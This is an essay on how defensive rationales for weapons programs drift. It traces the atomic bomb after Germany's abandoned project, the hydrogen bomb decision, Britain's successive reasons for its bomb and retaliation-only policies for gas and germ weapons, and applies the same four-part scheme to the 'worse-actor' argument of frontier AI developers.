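# How defensive justifications for dangerous programs change: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and AI

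## What a defensive justification promises, and how it can change

During the Second World War, scientists in Britain and the United States began work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 some of them knew that Germany had given up the attempt. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

Governments have started other nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs on similar grounds. They argued that an enemy had the weapon or soon would, so their country had to have it too, or at least study it, to stay safe. A protective rationale is a stated reason that appeals to protection against someone else's use of the same capability. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) offer a related rationale, the worse-actor argument. They say that the technology is dangerous and that it is better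 for a careful developer to build it before a careless one does.

Some programs stopped when the danger passed, while others continued for a different reason or under looser limits. Drift is a change in a program's limits or stated reason that keeps the program going after the first reason has weakened. Drift is narrower than mission creep, the gradual growth of a project past its original goals, because a program can drift without growing.

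### Four parts of a protective rationale

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the bomb in Liverpool and then at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico, left an unusually complete example. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled how he had reasoned in 1939. Hitler might get the bomb, and the only way to keep him from using it would be to have one as well and threaten to retaliate. The Allied bomb was to exist "in order that it should not be used". That reasoning has four parts:

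- a named threat (a German bomb);
- a means of meeting it (an Allied bomb);
- a limit on use (only in reply, and with luck never);
- an end condition, meaning the circumstance in which the rationale itself says to stop (no German bomb left to deter).

Rotblat acted on the last of these. When he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, he resigned and returned to England. Most of his colleagues stayed, and the project continued with all four parts changed or gone.

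The threat is the easiest part of a defensive justification to replace. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard reminded the President in the *Szilard Petition* (1945) that the scientists had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and wrote that Germany's defeat had removed the danger. By then the bomb had a new purpose, to end the war with Japan quickly. A threat can also disappear years before anyone in the program finds out. Rotblat's later article, *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today, 2001), dates the practical end of the German project to 1942, two years before he learned that it had ended.

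One state's weapons program also creates a threat for other states. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1996) describes the view that nuclear weapons spread by a strategic chain reaction. Fear of what others might be building drove the American, British, German, Soviet and Japanese wartime programs, and each state that arms against its main rival then frightens another neighbour into arming. A government in this position can usually name a threat to justify its program, and some of those threats will be real.

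The means in Rotblat's case was deterrence, preventing an attack by making the enemy expect an unacceptable reply. Deterrence requires a working weapon, which can also be used for other purposes. A change is harder to see when the means is research, because of dual use, which means that the same material, equipment or knowledge can serve both harmful and harmless ends. Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, finds that the capabilities for developing, making and testing germ weapons are virtually identical to those that defensive programs and civilian laboratories use. A laboratory could therefore go from testing vaccines to testing weapons without buying much that an outsider would notice.

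The idea of studying a weapon in order to defend against it is also old. In 1920 the military officers who advised the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, called poison gas cruel, but no crueller than some other methods of fighting. They thought a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. They also recommended studying how armies might use gas, so that states could guard against its illegal use (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

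### Limits that loosen by themselves

The limit on use can change even when nobody rewrites it, as the 1925 Geneva Protocol shows. It bans using poison gas and what its drafters called bacteriological methods in war, but lets states develop, make and stockpile both. Zanders explains that, like a contract, it binds the parties only toward one another, so a state attacked with gas may reply with gas. This is called retaliation in kind. The ban also did not cover wars against colonies, insurgent groups or states that had not joined.

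Many governments stated this in reservations, the formal conditions a state attaches when it joins a treaty. A common reservation freed the state from its obligation to an enemy if that enemy, or any of the enemy's allies, broke the rule. So a government could promise never to use gas first, keep a stockpile for retaliation, and then be free to use gas against an enemy that hadn't used it, because that enemy's ally had.

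Two later treaties dealt with this by banning the weapons themselves. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germ and toxin weapons. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), it was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and it now has 189 parties. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention does the same for chemical weapons. It also obliges members to destroy their existing stocks and factories, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a page by the OPCW, the body that implements the treaty. Each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to make or use such weapons, in the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The 1972 treaty has nearly the same phrase. Members of either treaty therefore remain bound even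 if an enemy breaks it, and can no longer cite retaliation as a reason for owning the weapons it bans.

A government can still cite protection as a reason for studying dangerous germs and toxins, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids them only in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. A protective rationale is therefore close to a legal requirement for a laboratory that handles dangerous biological agents, and governments have a strong incentive to keep one on file.

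The end condition is the easiest part for founders to leave out, because they have to name a threat to get money but nobody makes them say when the money should stop. If an end condition exists, people can still postpone it. *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat's memoir of leaving the project, describes colleagues who had joined because of Germany and stayed on afterwards. Most of them wanted to see whether the calculations would prove right, and put off any debate about use until after the first test. Others put it off until Japan surrendered.

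### Drift, honest revision and pretext

A government can honestly revise its reasons for a program when the facts change and the new reason would have justified starting the program afresh. The test is whether the same government would set up the program if it did not already exist when the new reason appeared.

The new justification for the Soviet bomb could fairly easily stand without the original one. Soviet work, like the other wartime programs, had begun out of fear of what foreign laboratories might produce. In August 1945 the United States used the bomb it had built. Sagan quotes Stalin's reported demand that his officials supply atomic weapons as fast as possible, since Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. A Soviet government with no program would surely have started one that month.

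The American bomb is a harder case. It is hard to believe that the United States would have begun so large a project in the spring of 1945 to defeat Japan, if only because the war would probably have ended before the bomb was ready. The objection that most of the cost had already been incurred by then has some force, since it can be sensible to finish a project that it would not be sensible to start. Even Szilard's petition, which opposed using the bomb on Japan without public surrender terms, allowed that such attacks might be effective and that the country might in some circumstances have to resort to them. The term "drift" therefore describes the change in justification without condemning it. The old reason no longer supported the work, and the new one needed its own argument, including an explanation of why a nearly finished weapon should be used.

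A pretext, by contrast, is a protective rationale that those in charge never believed. Rotblat's memoir raises the possibility that the atomic bomb had one. He wrote that General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The evidence is thin, because Rotblat published the account some forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. A remark from 1944 also cannot settle what Groves believed when the work began, and his reasons may have drifted like everyone else's. Still, the account illustrates that people at different levels of a program can hold different beliefs about its purpose, since Rotblat's fear of Germany was sincere whatever Groves thought.

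Defensive justifications are also suspect because states can have other motives for building weapons. Sagan argues that nuclear weapons also serve bureaucratic and domestic political interests and can be symbols of a modern state, contrary to the common view that states build them simply because they face a military threat. An official who wants a program for one of these other reasons may well describe it in terms of security, and may half believe the description.

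Motives are hard to judge from the outside, and attempts to judge them easily become circular. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, Milton Leitenberg describes trying in 1970 to find features that separate offensive from defensive germ research. He decided that one could perhaps tell them apart, but that the answer depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the country's overall program. He called this the program's "intent", and conceded that the circularity took away much of the conclusion's value. Judgments of pretext have the same weakness, because someone who distrusts a government will see a pretext in the same record that someone who trusts it sees as a revision.

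### A test that starts with dates and decisions

It helps to leave motives until last and begin with things that documents can settle:

1. Write down the first end condition, using records from the time the program began. If nobody stated one, derive it from the threat. A program aimed at one enemy's weapon has done its work once that enemy can no longer get the weapon.
2. Ask whether the condition was met, and when people in the program could have known.
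3. See who decided what followed.

The third step matters most. If people with the power to close the program looked at the new facts and chose to continue, that is some evidence of revision, though the new reason must still be good enough to justify starting the program. If nobody made a decision, or if the only people who did were those whose work depended on the answer, drift is more likely. In *Physics Today*, Rotblat attributes the undiminished pace of work on the bomb after Hitler's defeat largely to inertia. Some seventy scientists signed Szilard's petition to the one person who could have ruled on the bomb's use, but he did not see it before the first bomb fell. Secrecy makes this problem worse because it reduces the number of people who could make the decision. Koblentz argues that the intense secrecy around germ warfare programs impedes civilian control over them.

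In an invented case, a country believes that its neighbour is breeding a wheat disease as a weapon, and sets up a laboratory to grow small amounts of the disease and test resistant crops. In the founding memo, the government forbids outdoor trials and promises to close the laboratory when the neighbour closes its breeding station. In the sixth year, the neighbour closes the station and lets foreign scientists walk through the empty building. The laboratory's director writes to the ministry that other countries could also breed the disease as a weapon, and asks for outdoor trials to make the tests realistic. The ministry approves the request along with forty other grants.

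The laboratory was meant to end when the neighbour's station closed. The station closed in year six, but the laboratory continued because of a decision by the director and a routine budget round. This is drift, and both the threat and the limit have changed. It would have been revision if the cabinet had reviewed the laboratory, found that a third country had begun breeding the disease, and concluded that it would found such a laboratory that day if it did not already have one. If a letter were then found from the first year in which the minister admitted knowing that the neighbour's station bred only wheat, the whole rationale would have been a pretext, and examining what happened in year six would not have revealed it.

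### The same four parts in AI

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest level of capability that anyone has reached. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, uses a more measurable definition. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training that modifies the model. The law also defines catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level help in creating a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and a model's escape from its developer's control, if either could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

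The worse-actor argument fits the four-part scheme, except that its end condition is hard to define. The threat is a less careful developer, the means is to build the technology first, and the limits are the safeguards a company promises to have in place before it goes further. Germany was one country, and intelligence officers could find out whether it had a bomb project, but "someone less careful" may be anybody. If one rival slows down or becomes more careful, another can take its place in the argument, so a developer that means to stop at some point has to state that point separately.

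### What chosen cases cannot show

Programs that drifted make better stories than programs that closed on schedule, so historians have more reason to write about them. Cases chosen because they drifted can show how drift happens, but not how often. Estimating the frequency would require a list of every program that began with a protective rationale, including the small ones that ended quietly, and secrecy makes such a list very hard to compile. Even the number of germ weapons programs is uncertain. Koblentz reports that the count of suspected states rose from four in 1972 to thirteen about thirty years later. Leitenberg notes that the US government, which also arrived at thirteen, publicly named only nine of those states and never disclosed its evidence.

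Some programs have also stopped. South Africa built six atomic weapons in the 1980s, citing a Soviet threat and the Cuban forces in Angola, then halted the program in 1989 and destroyed the weapons in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the military threats had receded. Sagan gives this as the standard security explanation of the case, but he thinks scholars accept security explanations too readily.

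## The atomic bomb after the German threat ended

Fear of a German bomb brought scientists into the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, and helped the project get priority for money and materials. The officials in charge also wanted the bomb because such a powerful weapon could decide the war against either Germany or Japan. So when the threat of a German bomb disappeared in late 1944, nobody had to argue for a new purpose. Japan was still fighting, the bomb was months from completion, and the plans needed little change. After Japan surrendered, the Soviet Union became the enemy that justified further work.

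### Two reasons from the start

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped to write, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The two men noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium ore from the Czech mines it had taken over. They asked for faster research, a supply of ore and an official to keep in touch with the physicists. They did not discuss when the United States should use such a bomb or when the work should end.

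British scientists went further two years later. The MAUD Committee (1941), which the British government had asked whether a uranium bomb was feasible, estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could supply three bombs a month, with material for the first by the end of 1943. Its members knew that Germany had gone to some trouble to get heavy water, a substance useful in nuclear research. They also wrote that the effort would not be wasted if the war ended first, "since no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a decisive weapon. This second argument doesn't depend on Germany or any other particular enemy, and it would stop applying only if there were complete disarmament, which the committee thought unlikely.

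American advisers made the same two points. In 1941 Compton advised in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that the country must not let an enemy be the first to put fission to military use. That November the uranium committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that fission explosives might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, made both points in a March 1942 memo, writing that successful use of the bomb might determine the outcome of the war and that it would be very serious if the enemy got there first.

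The German threat was probably still necessary to start the project at full scale. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of German work. But once the project existed, its orders did not mention Germany. In October 1942 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told Groves to produce the bomb as early as possible "so as to bring the war to a conclusion", and to save even a single day if he could. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, concludes that officials usually assumed from the outset that the bomb was a legitimate weapon for combat, and that most never questioned this. The scientist Rotblat's private rule was that the Allies should hold a bomb only so that nobody would use one. Bernstein found no sign that the government ever adopted it.

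### Japanese targets in 1943

On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, the small group that supervised the project, discussed where to use the first bomb. According to Groves's summary, reproduced in *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995), most of those present favoured a concentration of Japanese warships in the harbour of Truk, a Pacific island base. If the bomb failed to go off there, it would sink in water too deep for easy salvage. They preferred a Japanese target because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a dud, so fear of the German project was a reason to use the bomb against Japan.

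One conversation is a weak basis for saying that Japan was always the target. Makhijani himself calls the evidence fragmentary and thinks the committee was only speculating, since nobody could know in 1943 where the Japanese fleet would be when the bomb was ready. The other evidence is also indirect. Later that year the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb. The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the project after the war, saw this as proof of a Japanese target because the Air Force never meant to fly the B-29 in Europe. But the head of the Army Air Force also insisted on an American aircraft, and the main alternative was British.

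Perhaps more telling, Makhijani found no plans to use the bomb in Europe, even though the committee thought in August 1943 that one might be ready by the autumn of 1944, in time for hard fighting there. In April 1945 Groves wrote to Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

The scientists thought Germany was the first target. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani in 1995 that he had believed this until Germany surrendered, and that he was amazed by the 1943 discussion of targets. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, remembered it the same way. Groves had divided the project into compartments, so that people learned only what their own work required, and this allowed the scientists to keep their belief for about two years after the discussion.

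Roosevelt did hesitate once. In September 1944 he and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". A few days later he asked Bush whether to drop the bomb on Japan or only threaten to. Bush answered that the question could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. Bernstein found no reliable evidence that Roosevelt raised it again. The American copy of the Hyde Park agreement was misfiled because of its code name, "Tube Alloys". Officials did not see the text until late June 1945, after Roosevelt had died, and nobody seems to have noticed the word "perhaps".

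### What officials did when the threat ended

In November 1944 the Alsos Mission, which Groves had sent to Europe to find out how far German atomic research had got, reached Strasbourg with the advancing Allied armies. The captured German scientists refused to talk, but the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, then found a large collection of papers there, according to HistoryNet. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, reports that he concluded Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time.

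The scientists' rationale implied that they should stop once the German threat ended. Makhijani finds that the end of the threat made no difference to the project. By then officials had a strong interest in finishing. At times the project had used more top-priority ratings than all other Army and civilian programs combined, and some members of Congress wanted to know what the money was for. One of them, Senator Harry Truman, tried to investigate in 1944 and was refused. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, said that Congress would not investigate the project if it succeeded but would investigate nothing else if it failed. In March 1945 James Byrnes, then a senior aide to Roosevelt, warned the President that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism".

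The closest record found to a formal decision to continue is a note Groves made on 27 March 1945, after the under secretary of war asked him whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Groves said he had heard of no such thing, and that it would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of all who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead. They recognized that the original reason was about to lapse, but they settled the matter between themselves, and neither the project's head nor an official of the department that paid for it was well placed to rule against it.

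### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat gives several reasons for leaving in his 1985 essay. Groves's remark at dinner in March 1944 about subduing the Soviets shocked him because thousands of Soviet soldiers, then allies, were dying every day. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told him he foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat also saw how slowly the work was going, and reasoned that if the Americans needed this long with all their resources, the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first. He made up his mind when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and asked to leave.

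The security officers at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the agents had invented conversations for dates when he was elsewhere. The head of security admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Before Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve, he and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

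Rotblat told the story again to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989. In the transcript, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, Groves says that "one purpose" of the project is to subdue the Russians, where the essay has "the real purpose". The essay's wording would make the German threat look like a pretext, at least in Groves's own mind, while "one purpose" means only that he had more than one. The exact words are weak evidence either way, but the sentiment is easy to believe because Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis.

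Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, gives reasons to think Rotblat's departure was less simple. He reports biographer Andrew Brown's argument that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves had made an exception to let him in. In December 1944 Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists in the project who wanted to return to Paris to see their old chief, a known Communist. Chadwick could ease his own position by removing people who were not British. Rotblat himself had warned readers that he was leaving out personal matters that were not unimportant. For some years after the war, Rotblat continued to teach nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British bomb.

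In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris adds that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the remark that shocked him. Rotblat explained that until the end of 1944 he could not rule out a German shortcut. This fits his rationale, which depended on Germany's progress and not on Groves's opinions.

The dates allow both stories to be true. Rotblat told Sherwin that Chadwick gave him the news about Germany in October, and that he then decided to leave. If so, he made up his mind before the French quarrel, though the quarrel may have made Chadwick more willing to release him. But the October date rests on Rotblat's memory, and it surprised Sherwin, who had thought nobody knew that early. Rotblat admitted that the cover story was also partly true, because he was worried about his wife. His case remains good evidence that a participant could recognize that the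 program's original justification no longer held and act on it, but it is weaker evidence that conscience alone was enough to get a scientist out of Los Alamos.

### Why so few others left

Some of the scientists did not know that the threat had ended. Norris thinks Groves was convinced of this by early December 1944 but tried to restrict the news to keep people working. The Franck Report, discussed below, says the scientists who wrote it lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe, in May 1945, although the threat had ended in November.

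The scientists kept working during the ten weeks between Germany's surrender and the first test in July, though they knew Germany had been defeated. Asked late in life how he felt about his part, the physicist Richard Feynman replied rather ruefully that in the race against the clock he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Rotblat remembered that some colleagues stayed out of curiosity, some hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists had no scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. This judgment is harsh, and Rotblat, the one man who left, had talked to only some of his colleagues.

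Another reason to continue was more hopeful. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, recalled in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953) an impression that the bomb might mark the end of all great wars, not just the current one. Someone who believed this could see the weapon as more necessary after Germany's defeat, since only a working bomb would convince the world.

Where people worked also seems to have affected whether they had second thoughts. At Los Alamos they were rushing to assemble the weapon. The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had worked on the chain reaction and on plutonium, had solved its main problems by 1945, so its work had slowed and the project needed its staff less. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) attributes the second thoughts in Chicago to the extra time and distance this gave people there.

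### Objections that arrived late

On 11 June 1945 seven Chicago scientists, with James Franck as chairman, sent Stimson *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They said that knowledge of German work on the bomb had been the main motive for the American effort. They advised against a surprise attack on Japan, arguing that it would cost the United States public support around the world, start an arms race and damage the chances of international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Franck had taken part in Germany's chemical weapons program in the First World War and had seen those weapons introduced by surprise. Von Hippel (2010) suggests that this experience may have made him alert to the danger.

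No government body had the task of deciding whether to use the bomb. Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy, assumed the country would use it and discussed how. Over lunch on 31 May, some members discussed a demonstration but dismissed it because a failure might stiffen Japanese resistance. When the Franck Report arrived, the committee's four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, answered within days that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Bernstein notes that they were unaware the invasion of Japan was not due until November. Szilard's petition followed in July.

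Truman, who became President in April 1945, inherited advisers who assumed the bomb would be used. If he had rejected that assumption, he would have had to explain why he had shelved a $2 billion weapon in the middle of a war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

### Did the reason really change?

Wellerstein writes that the project's goal shifted gradually from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon, and that this makes scientists such as Szilard look as though they had changed their minds when it was the project that had changed. Bernstein's evidence suggests instead that officials never had a deterrent-only goal and wanted a weapon that would win the war. Japan had attacked the United States and was still fighting in August 1945, so by their rationale the work was not finished.

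A later disclosure by Groves supports this. According to TIME magazine, he said that Roosevelt had been "perfectly prepared" to use the bomb on Germany, and had told him and Stimson on 30 December 1944 that he would do so if necessary to make Germany surrender. The Allied advance was then stalled in the Battle of the Bulge. Groves was answering the charge that the United States had spared white Germans and bombed Asians, so he had a motive to remember it this way. His claim is also hard to reconcile with his own memo about Japan, although Japan could have been the expected target without Germany being ruled out. If he remembered correctly, Roosevelt was considering first use against a country that Groves already knew had no bomb. The purpose would have been to break a military stalemate, much as it later was with Japan.

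The reply is right about most of the officials, who kept pursuing the aim Stimson had given Groves between 1942 and August 1945. It does not apply to the scientists who had joined only to deter Hitler, and the project depended on them. Makhijani asks how many would have quit in 1943 if they had known about the discussion of Truk, and rightly says that nobody can answer. A program's purpose can therefore change for many of the people in it while its leaders' aim stays the same, as long as the leaders never have to tell the staff their reasons.

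The Soviet Union was a third reason, and historians disagree about how much it mattered. Szilard recalled Byrnes telling him in the spring of 1945 that the bomb would make the Russians more manageable. Bernstein thinks officials mainly wanted to end the war quickly, and that the secondary aim of impressing Moscow made them less inclined to look for alternatives. This seems the best reading of the documents. It also means that the Soviet Union, the next enemy, was already part of the case for the bomb before Japan surrendered.

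### The hydrogen bomb

Japan's surrender met the officials' own condition for ending the program, since Stimson had asked for a bomb to finish the war. Groves soon proposed a new condition, telling a congressional committee that the country should keep making bombs, at an estimated $500 million a year, until a workable international policy existed (TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported his testimony). No such policy emerged. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb, almost four years sooner than American officials had expected, as Houghton notes in a dissertation on atomic intelligence. Bush and his deputy James Conant had been much more accurate in May 1945, when they told the Interim Committee that the Soviets would need about four years, while Groves said twenty.

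The question now was whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had worked on the idea at Los Alamos during the war, years before the Soviet test.

In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Its members argued that the difficulty of delivering the bomb was the only limit on its power, and that a country could not confine such a weapon to military targets. Six of the eight members present, including Conant, thought the United States should never build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil in any light and wanted to invite other nations to join in renouncing it.

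The majority also answered the argument that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. They wrote that an American program would not deter the Soviets from trying, and that if the Soviets ever used such a weapon, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. McMillan (2018) writes in *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that Oppenheimer feared larger weapons would make matters worse by driving the Soviet Union to follow. His side thus accepted that the United States needed to deter the Soviet Union, but disputed that it needed a hydrogen bomb to do so.

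Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. According to participants, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it, and when they said yes, he said the United States had no choice. In public he said he had to make sure the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor, and that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

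Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb came much closer to an honest revision of the justification than anything in 1944 or 1945. He had heard a serious case against the weapon from experts, and the new threat was real. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since before 1949, so American restraint alone might not have prevented a Soviet one. A government with no nuclear program would very likely have started one that winter. The weakness was that Truman made ending the work depend on an agreement with the rival whose weapons justified it, and each side's program gave the other a reason not to agree.

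### Britain's successive reasons

Britain first justified its bomb project by the German threat and the MAUD Committee's general warning, but Churchill also had the Soviet Union in mind. Bush and Conant concluded during the war that he wanted the bomb for dealing with Moscow afterwards, and Bernstein thinks they were right. In 1943 Churchill also obtained Roosevelt's promise that neither country would use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent, which gave Britain a formal say in American decisions about its use.

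That partnership largely ended in 1946, when Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut off most nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain. When ministers balked at the cost of a British plant that October, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, insisted on going ahead. An official who was there recalled him saying that he did not want an American to talk to any future foreign secretary the way James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, had just talked to him. Germany was by then under Allied occupation, and the country the ministers most wanted to impress was the United States, an ally. In January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers secretly approved a British bomb, and Bevin argued that the country could not accept an American monopoly.

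Yet British ministers considered the new situation and deliberately founded a bomb program. Most of the wartime work had moved to North America, so Britain had to start almost from the beginning. Very few other people knew what the ministers had decided or why.

Britain tested its first bomb in 1952. From the 1950s, governments defended the force mainly as a deterrent to Moscow. By 1980, when Britain was preparing to buy American Trident missiles, officials argued that Soviet leaders might doubt that Washington would risk its own cities for Europe, and that a separate British force would give them a second centre of decision to worry about. The missiles entered service in 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved. In 2006 the government proposed renewing the system, arguing that nobody could rule out a nuclear threat to the country in the decades ahead. The MAUD Committee had made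 a similar argument in 1941.

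## How retaliation-only policies for gas and germ weapons were loosened

The officials who ran the atomic bomb project never promised to use the bomb only in retaliation, but several governments did adopt that limit for poison gas and later for germ weapons. A retaliation-only policy bars first use, so a country may use a weapon only after an enemy has used the same kind. The policy also gives a government a reason to build the weapon, because it can't retaliate in kind without one. Once the weapon exists, only the policy limits its use, and officials can rewrite the policy.

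The 1925 Geneva Protocol and the reservations many states attached to it let them stockpile gas for retaliation. The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975 (Wright 1990, *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*). For fifty years, American restraint therefore depended mainly on decisions by presidents and their advisers.

### Britain prepares to reply in kind

British planning for germ warfare began with a 1934 claim by the journalist Wickham Steed that German agents had tested the spread of bacteria in the Paris Metro and the London Underground. Two years later the government set up a committee on the subject under Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary. Its members treated germ warfare largely as a public health problem, and in 1937 they discussed a civilian bacteriological service for wartime. According to a review of *Britain and Biological Warfare*, the historian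 Brian Balmer's study of these committees, Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service grew out of this kind of planning.

Hankey seems to have changed his mind when France fell in June 1940. Paul Fildes, the bacteriologist who led the wartime research, later said that Hankey then accepted offensive preparation as the best means of defence. Frederick Banting, the Canadian co-discoverer of insulin, held the same view. The University of Bradford's *Cours No3* (2024) quotes him as arguing that the only safe defence against a weapon is the complete understanding gained by fully preparing to use it. That August a biological department opened at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence station. By 1942 the British had a plan to drop anthrax-laced cattle feed over Germany. TWZ's *The British Had A Plan To Drop Anthrax Laced Cattle Feed* describes the plan as a way to respond in kind to a German germ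 attack.

Banting's argument has some force, since it is hard to protect people from a weapon nobody understands. But it sets no limit on offensive work. If a safe defence requires full preparation for attack, a government can justify everything short of an attack as defensive.

Secrecy made the plan harder to defend as deterrence, because an enemy can't fear a weapon it doesn't know about. Bernstein, a historian of the atomic bomb decision, raised this doubt about Britain's wartime germ program. *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* dismisses his suggestion as unsupported and cites a survey of the program that the Chiefs of Staff approved in October 1944. Bernstein is surely right about deterrence, but a secret stock could still have existed only for retaliation.

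### The American germ program

The American germ weapons program went from a feasibility study to factories in about three years. *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, by Franz, Parrott and Takafuji, traces its start to 1941, when Stimson, the secretary of war, asked the National Academy of Sciences whether germ warfare was feasible. The academy answered that it was, and advised the government to reduce the country's vulnerability and to explore the offensive potential of bacteria. In April 1942 Stimson recommended a civilian advisory group to Roosevelt, but did not mention that the Army's Chemical Warfare Service had already begun research in 1941.

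The civilian agency started in mid-1942 with $200,000 and gave secret work to 28 universities. The Army received millions of dollars. By 1943 it had about 3,900 people at Camp Detrick in Maryland, and a production plant followed near Terre Haute, Indiana. Much of this effort was a response to a perceived German threat, although Japan's program was far more active.

Franz and colleagues report that Roosevelt and Churchill limited germ weapons to retaliation in the spring of 1942, and that both countries went on to build up arsenals. The policy barred only first use, so it allowed everything the U.S. Army was doing, including planning to destroy Japan's rice crop.

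### Roosevelt's pledge

Roosevelt's public statements on gas began as threats. In the *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, he said he had authoritative reports that Japan was using gas in China. He warned that if Japan continued, the United States would treat this as an attack on itself and retaliate "in kind and in full measure". On 8 June 1943 he extended the warning to all the Axis powers and, according to *Pressing at the Limits*, a study of wartime chemical policy, pledged that America would never be the first to use such weapons.

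The United States kept the promise through the end of the war, partly because of Roosevelt himself. In *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of government documents with commentary, Mauroni (2014) describes him as adamantly opposed to using chemical weapons except as a deterrent, even while his administration oversaw the largest build-up of them in American history. Roosevelt had also made the pledge in public, so breaking it would have hurt him politically. But he had said that Japan had already used gas against an ally, so he could have found a justification for using it if he had wanted one.

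A retaliation-only policy is vulnerable in wartime. In 1944 Churchill pressed his military chiefs to consider using gas, and only reluctantly accepted their advice against it. Schmidt argues in *Preparing for Poison Warfare* that historians have given Allied leaders too much credit for foresight and morality, and have not fully acknowledged how close those leaders came to a full-scale chemical attack. The policy held in 1944 partly because the generals did not want the weapon. If they had wanted it, the policy would have depended much more on Roosevelt's personal opposition, which could not outlast him.

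### How the United States dropped the rule in 1956

The retaliation-only rule lasted about eleven years after Roosevelt's death. A policy paper of February 1950, which Mauroni reprints in part, still allowed gas warfare "only in retaliation against its use by an enemy", and only if the President decided to use it. That June, five days after the Korean War began, a panel appointed by the defense secretary, the Stevenson Committee, recommended abandoning the rule. It argued that the country's security required the change.

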